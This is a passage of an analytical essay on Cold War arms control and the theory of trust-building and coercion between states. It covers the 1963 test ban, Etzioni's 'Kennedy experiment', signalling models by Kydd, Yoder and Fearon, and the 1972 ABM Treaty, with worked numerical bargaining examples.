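| August 1962 | West: either a complete ban with inspectors, or a ban in the three environments without them | Soviet Union refuses both |
| July 1963 | A ban in the three environments, with underground tests still allowed and no inspectors | Both sides accept |

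Burr and Montford attribute the Soviet refusal of two Western proposals in August 1962 to a dislike of inspection. But the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) describes the second proposal as a ban without inspection, so the Soviet Union must have had another reason to refuse it. By November 1961, the main remaining disagreement over a limited ban was whether underground tests would also stop. Khrushchev gave way on this in 1963, although the Western offer had hardly changed since August 1962.

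### From the missile crisis to the treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove similar American ones from Turkey. In the messages of 28 October that settled the crisis, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, both leaders said they wanted to move on to disarmament, and Kennedy named a test ban as a priority. But talks in January 1963 failed over the number of inspections. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted before the June speech, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2013).

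In the speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced the Moscow talks. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Soviet authorities stopped jamming the Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and printed it in full in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

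### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment"

In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of unilateral initiatives. Clinton St. Quarterly, which draws on Etzioni's study, describes a quick exchange of steps. Kennedy halted atmospheric tests, and the Soviets also refrained from them. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered an end to strategic bomber production. The hotline and the treaty followed. Real Time 1960s (1963) reported that in October Kennedy approved the sale of $250 million of wheat to the Soviet Union and said the two governments had similar views on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. None of these steps prevented either side from returning to its earlier policy.

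Etzioni thought the exchange stopped that autumn because it had gone too well. The administration feared that public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to offer their own initiatives. Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood, but responding risked losing control of the process. Osgood had worried mainly about a rival that ignored or exploited a concession, but here the rival responded and the government that had started the exchange was not ready to continue.

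According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. In 1964 both governments announced cuts in their production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, adds that they also reduced military spending and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. The two governments consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". The informal method at least achieved a reduction in fissile material production, whereas American presidents since Eisenhower had tried and failed to negotiate a complete end to it. But a state that already has plenty of fissile material gives up little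 by making less of it, so these cuts were not necessarily costly signals.

Kennedy was probably not deliberately following Osgood's plan, GRIT. The Belfer Center article reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Still, the speech could have persuaded Khrushchev even if it was not part of a plan.

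The test halt was a weak signal by Kydd's standard, because a hostile state could easily have made the same promise. The United States had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests, it could keep testing underground, and the promise lapsed if anyone else tested. The speech was a greater political risk. Bostdorff and Ferris (2014), in *John F. Kennedy at American University*, write that Kennedy's own anticommunist rhetoric had made compromise hard to defend, and that a senator from his party had said concessions on testing would "court war". The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech* adds that Kennedy kept the speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case they tried to stop it. Khrushchev may therefore have learned more from Kennedy's willingness to give the speech than from the halt.

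The direct evidence that the speech impressed the Soviets is not strong. Khrushchev called it the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, but he said this to the American envoy the day after the treaty was initialled, when he had good reason to be gracious. A CIA report of 11 June described a favourable Soviet reaction, but it relied on one Soviet official, who also wrongly expected the inspection problem to be easy to solve.

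### Other reasons for Khrushchev to agree

The missile crisis may have frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that, with the crisis over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. But he kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963, so fear alone does not explain the timing.

American military superiority is another possible cause. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) quotes Roger Hilsman, an official under Kennedy, who argued that an unfavourable strategic balance, the quarrel with China and too many demands on the Soviet budget led Khrushchev first to put missiles in Cuba and later to accept the treaty. But if weakness could lead to either confrontation or agreement, it cannot by itself explain why Khrushchev chose agreement. The United States was also ahead in 1959 and 1962, when the Soviet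 Union refused similar offers, and in 1961 the American lead gave the Soviets a reason to resume testing. That lead may have mattered more after Khrushchev tried and failed to offset it by putting missiles in Cuba.

Khrushchev also needed to spend less on arms. At the Moscow talks he proposed freezing military budgets, and a CIA briefing of 30 July 1963 suggested that he wanted calmer relations in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. The treaty itself saved little, since underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones, so it made economic sense for him only as a first step towards larger agreements. The *New York Review* essay argues that the West gave him almost nothing in return and that this helped bring about his fall in 1964, though it offers this as a belief.

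The split between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing better. A Chinese delegation began talks in Moscow on 5 July, ten days before the Western envoys did, and the two communist governments quarrelled bitterly. Harriman, the chief American negotiator, suggested in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* on 18 July that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty, so that China would be alone in refusing. The foreign editor of *Pravda* had told him much the same thing. Harriman still considered the theory "too nebulous" to affect the negotiations. Khrushchev showed no interest when Harriman hinted at joint action against China's nuclear programme, which suggests he wanted to embarrass China more than to stop it getting the bomb.

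The best evidence for choosing between these explanations would be records of what Khrushchev told his colleagues between April and 2 July 1963. If he decided to accept a limited ban before 10 June, the speech cannot have changed his mind. If he decided afterwards, we would need to know whether his reasons included Kennedy's sincerity, the cost of the arms race or the effect on China. The 65 documents that Burr and Montford collected all come from American government files, so apart from Khrushchev's own letters and reported remarks, they mostly record what Americans thought he wanted.

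The speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a treaty he already had other reasons to want, but it does not seem to have made him trust the West much more. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that on 15 July, five weeks after the speech, he withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. The treaty he signed was one each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

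### Agreements before the crisis

The superpowers made some progress on arms control before the Cuban crisis, although some accounts imply that they achieved nothing until it frightened them into acting. They began a moratorium in 1958, and in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions from the continent. A history of summit meetings in the Reagan Library's collection lists the treaty alongside the hotline and the test ban among the agreements that eased tension. The treaty was easier to reach because neither country had much at stake in Antarctica. An earlier proposal failed, however. In 1955 Eisenhower suggested that each side let the other fly over its territory, and the Soviets rejected the idea within two weeks.

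Confrontation did not reliably help either. The U-2 incident ended the best chance of a treaty in 1960, and the testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis. The Cuban missile crisis was different, partly because of how it ended. Bostdorff and Ferris think the outcome gave Kennedy more political capital to persuade Americans to accept a treaty. A president who had just made the Soviets withdraw their missiles could be conciliatory at less political risk.

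Kennedy also gave up very little leverage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, supported it on condition that the United States test vigorously underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its monitoring of other countries. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the treaty would prolong American technological superiority. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Fallout declined, but the arms race continued with underground tests. The State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concluded that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but set an important precedent for later arms control.

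## Why do friendly gestures often fail to persuade?

Khrushchev praised Kennedy's speech, yet five weeks later he withdrew his offer to admit inspectors. In the 2026 article that contrasts reassurance with coercive bargaining, Yoder argues that a sincere gesture can fail to win much trust because it is generally harder for a state to show that it is benign than to show that it is determined.

The argument applies only when a state is unsure what its rival wants and can protect itself in ways that hurt the rival, such as arming or restricting trade. Otherwise the rival has no reason to reassure it, so a government that gives up every means of protecting itself may also remove that reason. The rival's aims must also be fairly limited, because a very ambitious state would rather take what it wants at once than spend years looking harmless.

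### Why good behaviour by a rising state proves little

A state whose power is growing faster than its rival's has good reason to behave well for now, whatever its long-term aims. If it reveals hostile aims early, the rival is still strong enough to contain it by slowing its growth with trade limits, alliances or a military build-up. If it cooperates, it can keep growing until it is too strong to contain. The rival knows this, so it learns little from the good behaviour.

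Suppose a hostile rising state could seize something worth 3 today, but its rival would then contain it completely. If it waits, it can expect to take something worth 5. So it waits, and in the meantime it acts just like a benign state that does not want the prize.

Yoder's example is China, which by the early 2000s had done little to challenge the American-led order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation protected it from containment and kept its economy growing. The United States did not start a preventive war, but it began to compete with China as insurance. By contrast, rising power makes a show of resolve more believable, since a state willing to fight while it is weak will be even more willing once it is strong.

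### Why honest states hold back

A state can make its word believable by tying its hands, so that it suffers a penalty only if it breaks its word, or by sinking costs, which means accepting a loss in advance. An honest state would rather tie its hands, because it will never suffer the penalty. A leader who really intends to fight can tie their hands with a public threat, since voters may punish a leader who backs down. Yoder finds few equivalent ways for a state to tie its hands when it wants to reassure an adversary. Voters are less inclined to punish a leader who abandons a concession to an adversary. In the experiments Yoder cites, this penalty was either weaker than the penalty for abandoning a threat or absent.

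Most reassuring acts therefore have drawbacks even for a benign state. A state that cuts its army to calm one rival also becomes weaker against its other rivals. It could instead buy only defensive weapons. But if these are the most efficient weapons available, many hostile states will buy them too, so buying them reveals little about a state's intentions. If they are not, a benign state has to spend more for the same security. Benign states may respond by sending weaker signals, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

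A state may also fail to cooperate because another state is already doing the work. In the late nineteenth century, Britain tried to judge whether the United States, a rising power with high tariffs, shared its preference for an open world economy. The tariffs could have meant that the Americans opposed such an economy, or that they were happy to use open British markets without opening their own. Yoder thinks the United States has had the same difficulty interpreting China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods.

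The claim that reassurance usually costs more is plausible but unmeasured. It rests on the kinds of signal that scholars have studied, and Yoder says that how often states actually use each kind is an empirical question.

### Which issue does a gesture concern?

States can agree on some issues and clash on others, and an observer often cannot tell which issue lies behind an action. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's push to control the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control over shipping and national identity. The United States has little interest in the islands themselves, so China's push would pose no great threat to it if the motive were resources or national identity, but would if the motive were control over shipping.

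A hostile state will claim the more harmless motive. Nazi Germany told the British and French in the 1930s that it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans. But unfriendly behaviour can mislead observers too. The United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century, and these mattered far more to the Americans. As the United States grew more powerful, the disputes ended in its favour, and the two countries turned out to agree on most of the larger issues that remained.

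States that bargain openly have less reason to hide their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made the American commitment to Berlin more believable.

This ambiguity is a problem for any plan to build trust on an easy issue and then move to a hard one. Kydd suggested that cooperation on a trade treaty could prepare two states for a security treaty. Yoder replied that a state may be benign about trade and hostile about security. If so, a gesture is more informative when it concerns the same issue as the later agreement.

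### The cost of rewarding every friendly act

Under Osgood's plan, GRIT, a government answers each friendly step with a larger one. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, show with a formal model that if a state reliably rewards cooperation and punishes defection, even hostile rivals have a strong incentive to cooperate. The state gets more cooperation now, but it learns less about its rival from each of the rival's friendly acts.

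Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the trade-off. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile. A benign rival always cooperates, while a hostile one cooperates only if the reward is greater than what it gives up, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10.

| | Strong reciprocity | Weak reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for cooperating | 9 | 3 |
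| Hostile rivals that cooperate | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the rival cooperates | 95% | 65% |
| Trust after the rival cooperates | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The state nearly always gets cooperation under strong reciprocity, but its trust barely moves from 0.50. It can learn a good deal from its rival's actions when reciprocity is weak, though it gets much less cooperation.

The better policy depends on why the state wants cooperation. Whether the rival is benign hardly matters if the state wants both sides to stop testing and can see from a distance whether the rival has stopped. It matters more if the state will later have to rely on the rival in ways it cannot check.

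### Can limited containment make friendliness more believable?

A declining state can also learn more about a rising rival's intentions by reducing what a hostile one would gain from waiting. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a policy of limited containment that applies even while the rising state cooperates. In the earlier example, a hostile state gave up a prize worth 3 because it expected one worth 5 later. If the declining state slows the hostile state's growth enough to reduce the later prize to 2, the hostile state does better to seize the 3 now. A benign state still doesn't want to take anything, so its restraint now distinguishes it from a hostile one.

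Real hostile states would vary in patience. If trust starts at 0.50 and limited containment leads 60% of hostile states to reveal themselves, trust in the states that continue to cooperate rises to 0.71. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, such signals carry enough information to stop the declining state from starting a preventive war, even during large shifts in power. Preventive war is rational for the declining state only once it knows that the rising state is hostile.

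Getting this information harms benign states, because the declining state contains them too. The containment must be strong enough to change a hostile state's behavior. If it only reduced the later prize from 5 to 4, a hostile state would still wait, and the containment would harm a benign one without producing the information. The declining state also cannot promise to lift containment as soon as its rival behaves well, because a hostile rival would then have a reason to pretend again. This makes hedging hard to combine with GRIT on the same issue.

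The numerical example also leaves out what the rising state learns about its rival. A benign state that faces trade limits despite its good behaviour may conclude that its rival is hostile and start to arm, as in the spiral model. Whether hedging helps then depends on the declining state's ability to avoid this reaction by keeping the containment mild enough or explaining it well enough.

Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, reach a similar result with a model in which the rising state chooses how far to challenge its rival. The rival can do nothing, take moderate measures against it or go to war. They find that having the moderate option prevents war and lets the rising state show its preferences by holding back. They assume that the moderate response limits the shift in power. Export limits that hardly slowed a rival down, for example, would not have this effect.

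Withdrawal can also test a rival's intentions. In a 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder argues that a declining state can pull back from one region and see what its rival does there, since a hostile state will be more tempted to act once nothing restrains it. Yoder applies this to Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900, which preceded its rapprochement with the United States, and to the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe before the Cold War. The cases largely fit the theory, but the leaders were mostly unaware that they might learn anything this way, so the cases are weak evidence that a government could run such a test on purpose. If the rival turns out to be hostile, the people who live in the region also suffer much of the harm.

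All of these models assume that governments draw logical conclusions from what they see. In *Political Signaling in an Uncertain World*, an interview with Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), Yoder acknowledges that people do not form beliefs fully rationally, so real signalling departs systematically from the theory. It is difficult to find out how far it departs because beliefs are hard to measure.

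### Misread gestures

The discussion so far has assumed that each side correctly sees what the other did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate three kinds of ignorance that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is a state's uncertainty about what its rival wants or is able to do. Misperception is seeing the rival's action wrongly. Misunderstanding is not knowing how the rival saw the state's own past actions, or how much the rival trusts it now. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with existing policy, while China regarded it as a serious escalation. Americans who did not realise this could easily mistake China's response for unprovoked hostility.

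Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two states that take turns to move first. A friendly act has a small chance of looking hostile, hostile acts are always seen correctly, and each state considers only its immediate payoff. Suppose a benign state gets 1 from peace, 0 from conflict, 0.5 from attacking a peaceful rival and −1 from being attacked while peaceful. If a friendly act has a 5% chance of looking hostile, the state will make the first friendly move only if it believes there is at least about a 53% chance that its rival is benign.

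Suppose two benign states start with trust of 0.90 in each other. The first makes a friendly move, but the second misreads it, so its trust falls to 0.31 and it responds with hostility. The first state cannot tell whether its rival is hostile or misread the move, so its own trust falls to 0.47, below the 0.53 it needs. Both states then stay hostile for good, although both wanted peace.

If both states can see that one has misread the other's friendly move, the state that made the move understands why its rival has turned hostile. It keeps making friendly moves until the rival reads one correctly, so two benign states eventually reach peace. This is a good argument for asking a rival how it interpreted an action, which a hotline could make possible.

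The third version of the model gives each state a very short memory. A state sees that relations are bad but not how they became so, and after enough time it reasons that a mistake could have been the cause. With the numbers above, it tries a friendly move every third round. Clearer information makes accidental conflicts rarer, but each one can last longer because a hostile-looking act is then much stronger evidence of hostility. If the chance of misperception is only 1%, the state tries a friendly move only every twelfth round.

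### Private messages and leaks

Osgood wanted governments to announce their gestures in public. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* gives a reason for caution. In its model, the older member of one group can privately send a reassuring message to a younger member of the other, but must sacrifice something to do so. Hostile groups always fight, but they can send the message as a trick. If the sacrifice is too small, so many hostile groups send the message that it persuades nobody. If the sacrifice is too large, nobody sends it. Between these extremes, benign players sometimes send the message after an alarming experience, and fewer conflicts begin.

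The model then adds a small chance that a message and its result will leak to all later players. A leaked success can lead them to expect peace and so bring it about, but a leaked failure can convince them that reconciliation is hopeless and, for some parameter values, make conflicts last longer. In the model, private channels therefore work better unless the public on both sides is ready to forgive after a single success.

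This need not contradict Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that open misperceptions do less harm than hidden ones. In their model, both sides learn that someone made a mistake, whereas a leaked failure shows only that an attempt at peace did not work. A government can reduce both dangers by making its first approach in private and checking how the rival understood it.

### Is there always a suitable signal?

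A benign state may fail to convince others of its intentions because it is rising, or it may refuse to disarm because it has another enemy. Kydd replies to pessimists that benign states can always find a concession of the right size. Yoder reports that Kydd also concludes that if reassurance fails, the natural interpretation is that at least one side was hostile. That inference seems unsafe because Kydd's model leaves out rising states and states with other enemies, and it treats a state as either benign or hostile on every issue.

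Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible. Even when power is shifting, signals can carry enough information to prevent a full preventive war between benign states, though they often cannot prevent lesser forms of competition.

Words alone can sometimes be informative if the speaker has two audiences. *Power Shifts, Multiple Audiences and Credible Reassurance* models a rising state that faces two powers with very different preferences, so any public statement that reassures one risks opposition from the other. The statement is more believable if it favours the weaker power, because a state that only wanted to avoid trouble would side with the stronger one. The article applies this to China's reassurance of Russia, but the argument is less useful to a state that wants to reassure its strongest rival.

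When two states deeply mistrust each other, decisions at home may be a better way to start than concessions to the rival. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that a leader's domestic choices can affect their international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. A state that cuts its weapons suffers if the rival does not follow, but if it frees political prisoners or reforms its economy, most of the good and bad effects on it are the same whatever the rival does. A benign government can therefore act as it prefers at home without much fear that its rival will exploit it.

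In Kydd's two-round game, with trust of 0.1, a first concession separates benign from hostile states only if it is worth between 0.20 and 0.25 of the final agreement. That range would widen if each state's payoff from the first step depended partly on its own preferences alone, and benign states liked the step while hostile ones disliked it. If a quarter of the payoff were independent of the rival, the upper limit would rise to 0.57, and if half were, there would be no upper limit at any level of trust. The lower limit would remain, so the step would still have to be important enough that a hostile state would not take it just to appear benign.

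Mikhail Gorbachev's early reforms in the Soviet Union seem to fit this pattern. In 1986 he released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and over the next two years the government relaxed censorship, allowed some private business and let many more Soviet Jews emigrate. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Gorbachev also made concessions on weapons in these years, so it is hard to say how much trust the reforms won by themselves.

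The reforms do not have to be liberal. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American officials wondered whether he was secretly a communist. He suppressed communists at home and reorganised the economy while Washington waited, and Kennedy received him at the White House before the year ended. As a dependent ally, South Korea had far more reason than a rival power to seek American approval, but the case shows that observers look for signs of shared aims, which may have little to do with democracy.

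Other states can learn what a government wants abroad from a domestic decision only if the two are connected. Often they are not, and a government may liberalise its economy precisely to become a stronger competitor. Rivals also cannot easily request this kind of signal. If a government frees prisoners because another state offered a reward, others learn less about that government's own preferences, just as rewards make friendly acts less informative.

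## How can pressure lead to an agreement?

A state that cannot convince its rival that it means no harm may still get an agreement by making the rival worse off without one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) treats the state that loses less without a deal as having more bargaining power, because it can more easily wait.

### A numerical example

In a made-up example, two states could share benefits worth 100 a year under an agreement, but would get only 30 each without one. The agreement therefore adds 40 to their combined 60. If they split that gain evenly, each gets 20 more than it would without a deal, or 50 a year.

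One state, the sender, now restricts exports to the other, the target. The sender loses some trade, so its no-deal payoff falls to 25, but the target's falls to 10. An agreement that ends the restrictions creates a gain of 65. Each state gets its no-deal payoff plus half of that gain, 32.5, so the sender gets 57.5 and the target gets 42.5. The sender's share is always 50 plus half the difference between its no-deal payoff and the target's, here 50 + (25 − 10)/2. Pressure therefore improves the sender's terms only if it lowers the target's no-deal payoff more than the sender's. If it had cut both payoffs to 15, the states would still have split the benefits 50/50.

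Over ten years, an agreement signed immediately gives the sender 500. If the sender applies pressure for two years first, it gets 2 × 25 = 50 during those years and 8 × 57.5 = 460 afterwards, or 510 in all. The sender therefore gains 10 from applying pressure, while the target loses 140, ending up with 360 instead of 500.

The wait may also be dangerous. Suppose that each year without an agreement ends with a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves the sender with nothing from then on, and that an agreement removes this danger. The sender can then expect

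25 + 25(1 − *p*) + 460(1 − *p*)².

This falls to 500 when *p* is about 1.1%, which wipes out the gain from waiting. With a risk of 10% a year, the total is about 420. The result is sensitive to other assumptions too:

| Assumption changed | Sender's total with a deal at once | Sender's total with pressure first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 510 |
| Pressure takes three years to work | 500 | 477.5 |
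| The target retaliates, cutting the sender's no-deal payoff to 20 | 500 | 480 |
| Disaster risk of 10% a year until there is a deal | 500 | 420 |
| The states expect to deal with each other for 20 years | 1,000 | 1,085 |

In all these cases the target would have signed a fair agreement at the start, and the sender used pressure only to get a better one. The case for pressure is stronger if the rival would otherwise refuse any deal. Suppose the target expects to win the race and so values having no deal at 75 a year, while the sender's no-deal payoff is 30. These add up to 105, so an agreement worth 100 cannot make both better off. If pressure cuts the target's payoff to 55 and the sender's to 25, an agreement creates a gain of 20, and the sender receives 35 a year. Two years of pressure followed by a deal then give the sender 330 over the ten years, compared with 300 if it does nothing.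 The risk of disaster now favours pressure, because without a deal the danger lasts ten years instead of two. At 10% a year, the sender can expect about 274 with pressure and 195 without it. A government therefore needs to know whether its rival would accept a reasonable agreement now, which is usually what it is least sure about.

In the first example, applying pressure is wasteful even for the sender. If the target had been certain that the restrictions would come and last, it would have done better to accept 42.5 a year immediately, for a total of 425 instead of 360, and the sender would have received 575. Targets hold out because they doubt that the sender will keep up the pressure or because they hope to outlast it.

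### Showing resolve

The distinction between tying hands and sinking costs comes from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), which describes them as two ways leaders can persuade a rival that they will not give way. A leader can tie their hands with a public vow, for example, or sink costs by mobilising troops.

Suppose a concession from the rival is worth 10 to a resolved state, and 6 to an irresolute one that would back down if the rival resisted. To prove its resolve by spending money, the resolved state must spend at least 6, because an irresolute state would spend anything less to win a prize worth 6. That leaves the resolved state with at most 4, even if the rival concedes. With a public vow, it keeps the whole 10 if the rival concedes, but its leader cannot easily retreat if the rival does not. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands this way,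 although it creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal.

Many measures cost money, which may show resolve, and also leave a government better off if there is no agreement. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government pays for a mobilisation whatever the outcome, but that mobilising also improves its chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Slantchev thinks earlier scholars dismissed mobilisation as a signal because they looked only at its cost. A new weapon also costs money and, if it works well, leaves its owner better off without an agreement.

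Bargaining states have reason to exaggerate both how much they want and how badly they want it. Yoder notes that a state may pretend to care about more of a disputed asset than it does, so that its rival will concede the part it values. A rival that expects this will discount the state's opening demands, and the state may then need stronger measures to be believed. Those measures can cause trouble later, because a leader who has publicly vowed to keep sanctions will find it harder to make a credible promise to lift them.

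### Does a reputation for resolve matter?

Governments sometimes stand firm on a minor issue because they think yielding would invite further demands. During the Cold War, American leaders feared that if one country fell to communism, other American allies would be in danger. Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. A state that accepts harsh terms reveals that it is weak, and its rival can use this knowledge to demand more next time.

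*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) discusses Todd Sechser's argument that weak states are hard to coerce because they cannot trust a strong state to stop after the first concession, so they fight to earn a reputation for toughness. Debs objects that Sechser gets this result by assuming that the weak state expects more future disputes than the strong one does. In standard models, the strong state has more reason to worry about its reputation because it has more commitments to protect. In Debs's own model, the fear of later demands does not by itself cause war. Instead, the weaker side insists on better terms at the start to make up for what it expects to lose later. Pressure is still less effective as a result, because the state applying it has to offer more for the same concession.

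These models assume that governments judge a rival's resolve by its past behaviour, but scholars disagree about whether they do. Daryl Press concluded in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis look mainly at the rival's present power and interests. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking Soviet threats seriously. A 2015 statistical study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face challenges afterwards. The two findings may be compatible, since reputation could influence whether a state is challenged but matter less during a crisis, when the challenger has already taken it into account. But weakness could also explain the link, by making some states more likely both to back down and to be challenged. Reputation alone is therefore a poor reason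 to keep up a costly policy towards a rival that can see the balance of power for itself.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

States in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate more easily when they expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon accepts this in a 1998 article but adds that the states must first agree on terms, and that the same expectation makes agreeing harder.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each prefers a different one. They enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the agreement it prefers and both go without cooperation until one gives in. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either may cheat.

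The agreement is easier to enforce if the states care about the future, can detect cheating quickly and would be hurt by a breakdown. A lopsided agreement is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. It will accept such terms only if it would suffer badly without an agreement. A sender that uses pressure to get 57.5 instead of 50 may therefore find that its rival abandons the agreement sooner.

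Caring about the future has the opposite effect on bargaining. Better terms are worth more if they will last for decades, and a year's delay seems a smaller sacrifice. In the numerical example above, the sender comes out ahead over ten years only if the target gives in within about 2.3 years, but over 20 years it can wait about 4.6 years.

Fearon derives the average wait when the two states do not agree at once. Let the benefits of cooperation be worth 1 a year in total, and let *d* be the difference between the better and the worse terms. Each state loses *c*₁ or *c*₂ a year while there is no agreement, and both discount the future at a rate *r*. The average wait is

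*d* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*)].

In one of Fearon's examples, *d* is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate *r* is 10%. The average wait is then one year, and the states agree within the first year about 63% of the time. If *r* were only 2%, the formula would give an average wait of five years and about an 18% chance of agreement in the first year. With *r* at 10%, pressure that raises one state's yearly loss from 5 to 10 cuts the average wait from one year to eight months.

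These figures come from the slowest equilibrium, and in others one side may concede immediately. They also assume that each state knows how much the other is losing. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows only its own yearly loss, which lies between 1 and 2. With a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 2 gives in at once, one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.2 for about eleven. Holding out is a credible signal of strength, because only a state that can bear the lack of a deal will do it for long. Fearon's formula implies that the first of two such states gives in after about three years on average. They lose those years because neither can tell at first which of them is stronger, and the delay could do great harm if the technology is dangerous.

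The American approach to arms control in the 1950s may have been a war of attrition of this kind. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". He supported Eisenhower's proposal for mutual overflights that summer, but mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control while the United States continued a race it was winning.

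The historian Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If so, the two sides had nothing to bargain over. Fearon replies that Eisenhower and Dulles did regard the race as costly but expected the Soviets to tire first, and thought the result would be worth the wait. On either reading, the approach did not succeed soon. The U.S. Department of Defense's history *SALT II* records that by 1972 the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority in strategic weapons into parity.

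A deadline can shorten a standoff if both sides believe it will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the main concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let three such deadlines pass. Fearon suggests that one of these deadlines was less credible because the law allowed an extension. The same reasoning implies that rival states would settle sooner if both thought an agreement on a technology would soon become impossible.

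Fearon's result depends partly on the assumption that only two agreements are possible. When states can propose compromises, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. Fearon also could not measure how patient leaders were, so the historical evidence is only a first check. The cases available for study are also biased. States that expect cheating may never negotiate seriously, so the negotiations that historians can examine will tend to be those where the main difficulty was agreeing on terms. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the superpowers fit this pattern. By the time they began in 1969, satellites could monitor missile sites without inspectors, and the two sides argued mostly about which weapons to limit and at what levels.

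### Trading away missile defence

A bargaining chip is something a state acquires or keeps in order to trade it for a concession. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors at 12 sites to shoot down incoming missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes how Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to trade this anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. They nearly lost Safeguard in August 1969, when the Senate divided evenly over it and only the vice president's casting vote saved it.

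Safeguard worried the Soviet negotiators. In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviets had decided that a race in missile defences was not in their interest, and the proposal let them keep the system they already had around Moscow. They responded so favourably that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried about a leak, since Congress would be even less willing to fund Safeguard if it knew the Soviets would accept a minimal system. The Soviets later pressed for an agreement on defences alone. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that Nixon and Kissinger insisted on linking limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles, which they saw as the way to restrain the growth of the Soviet missile force.

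Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, with 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

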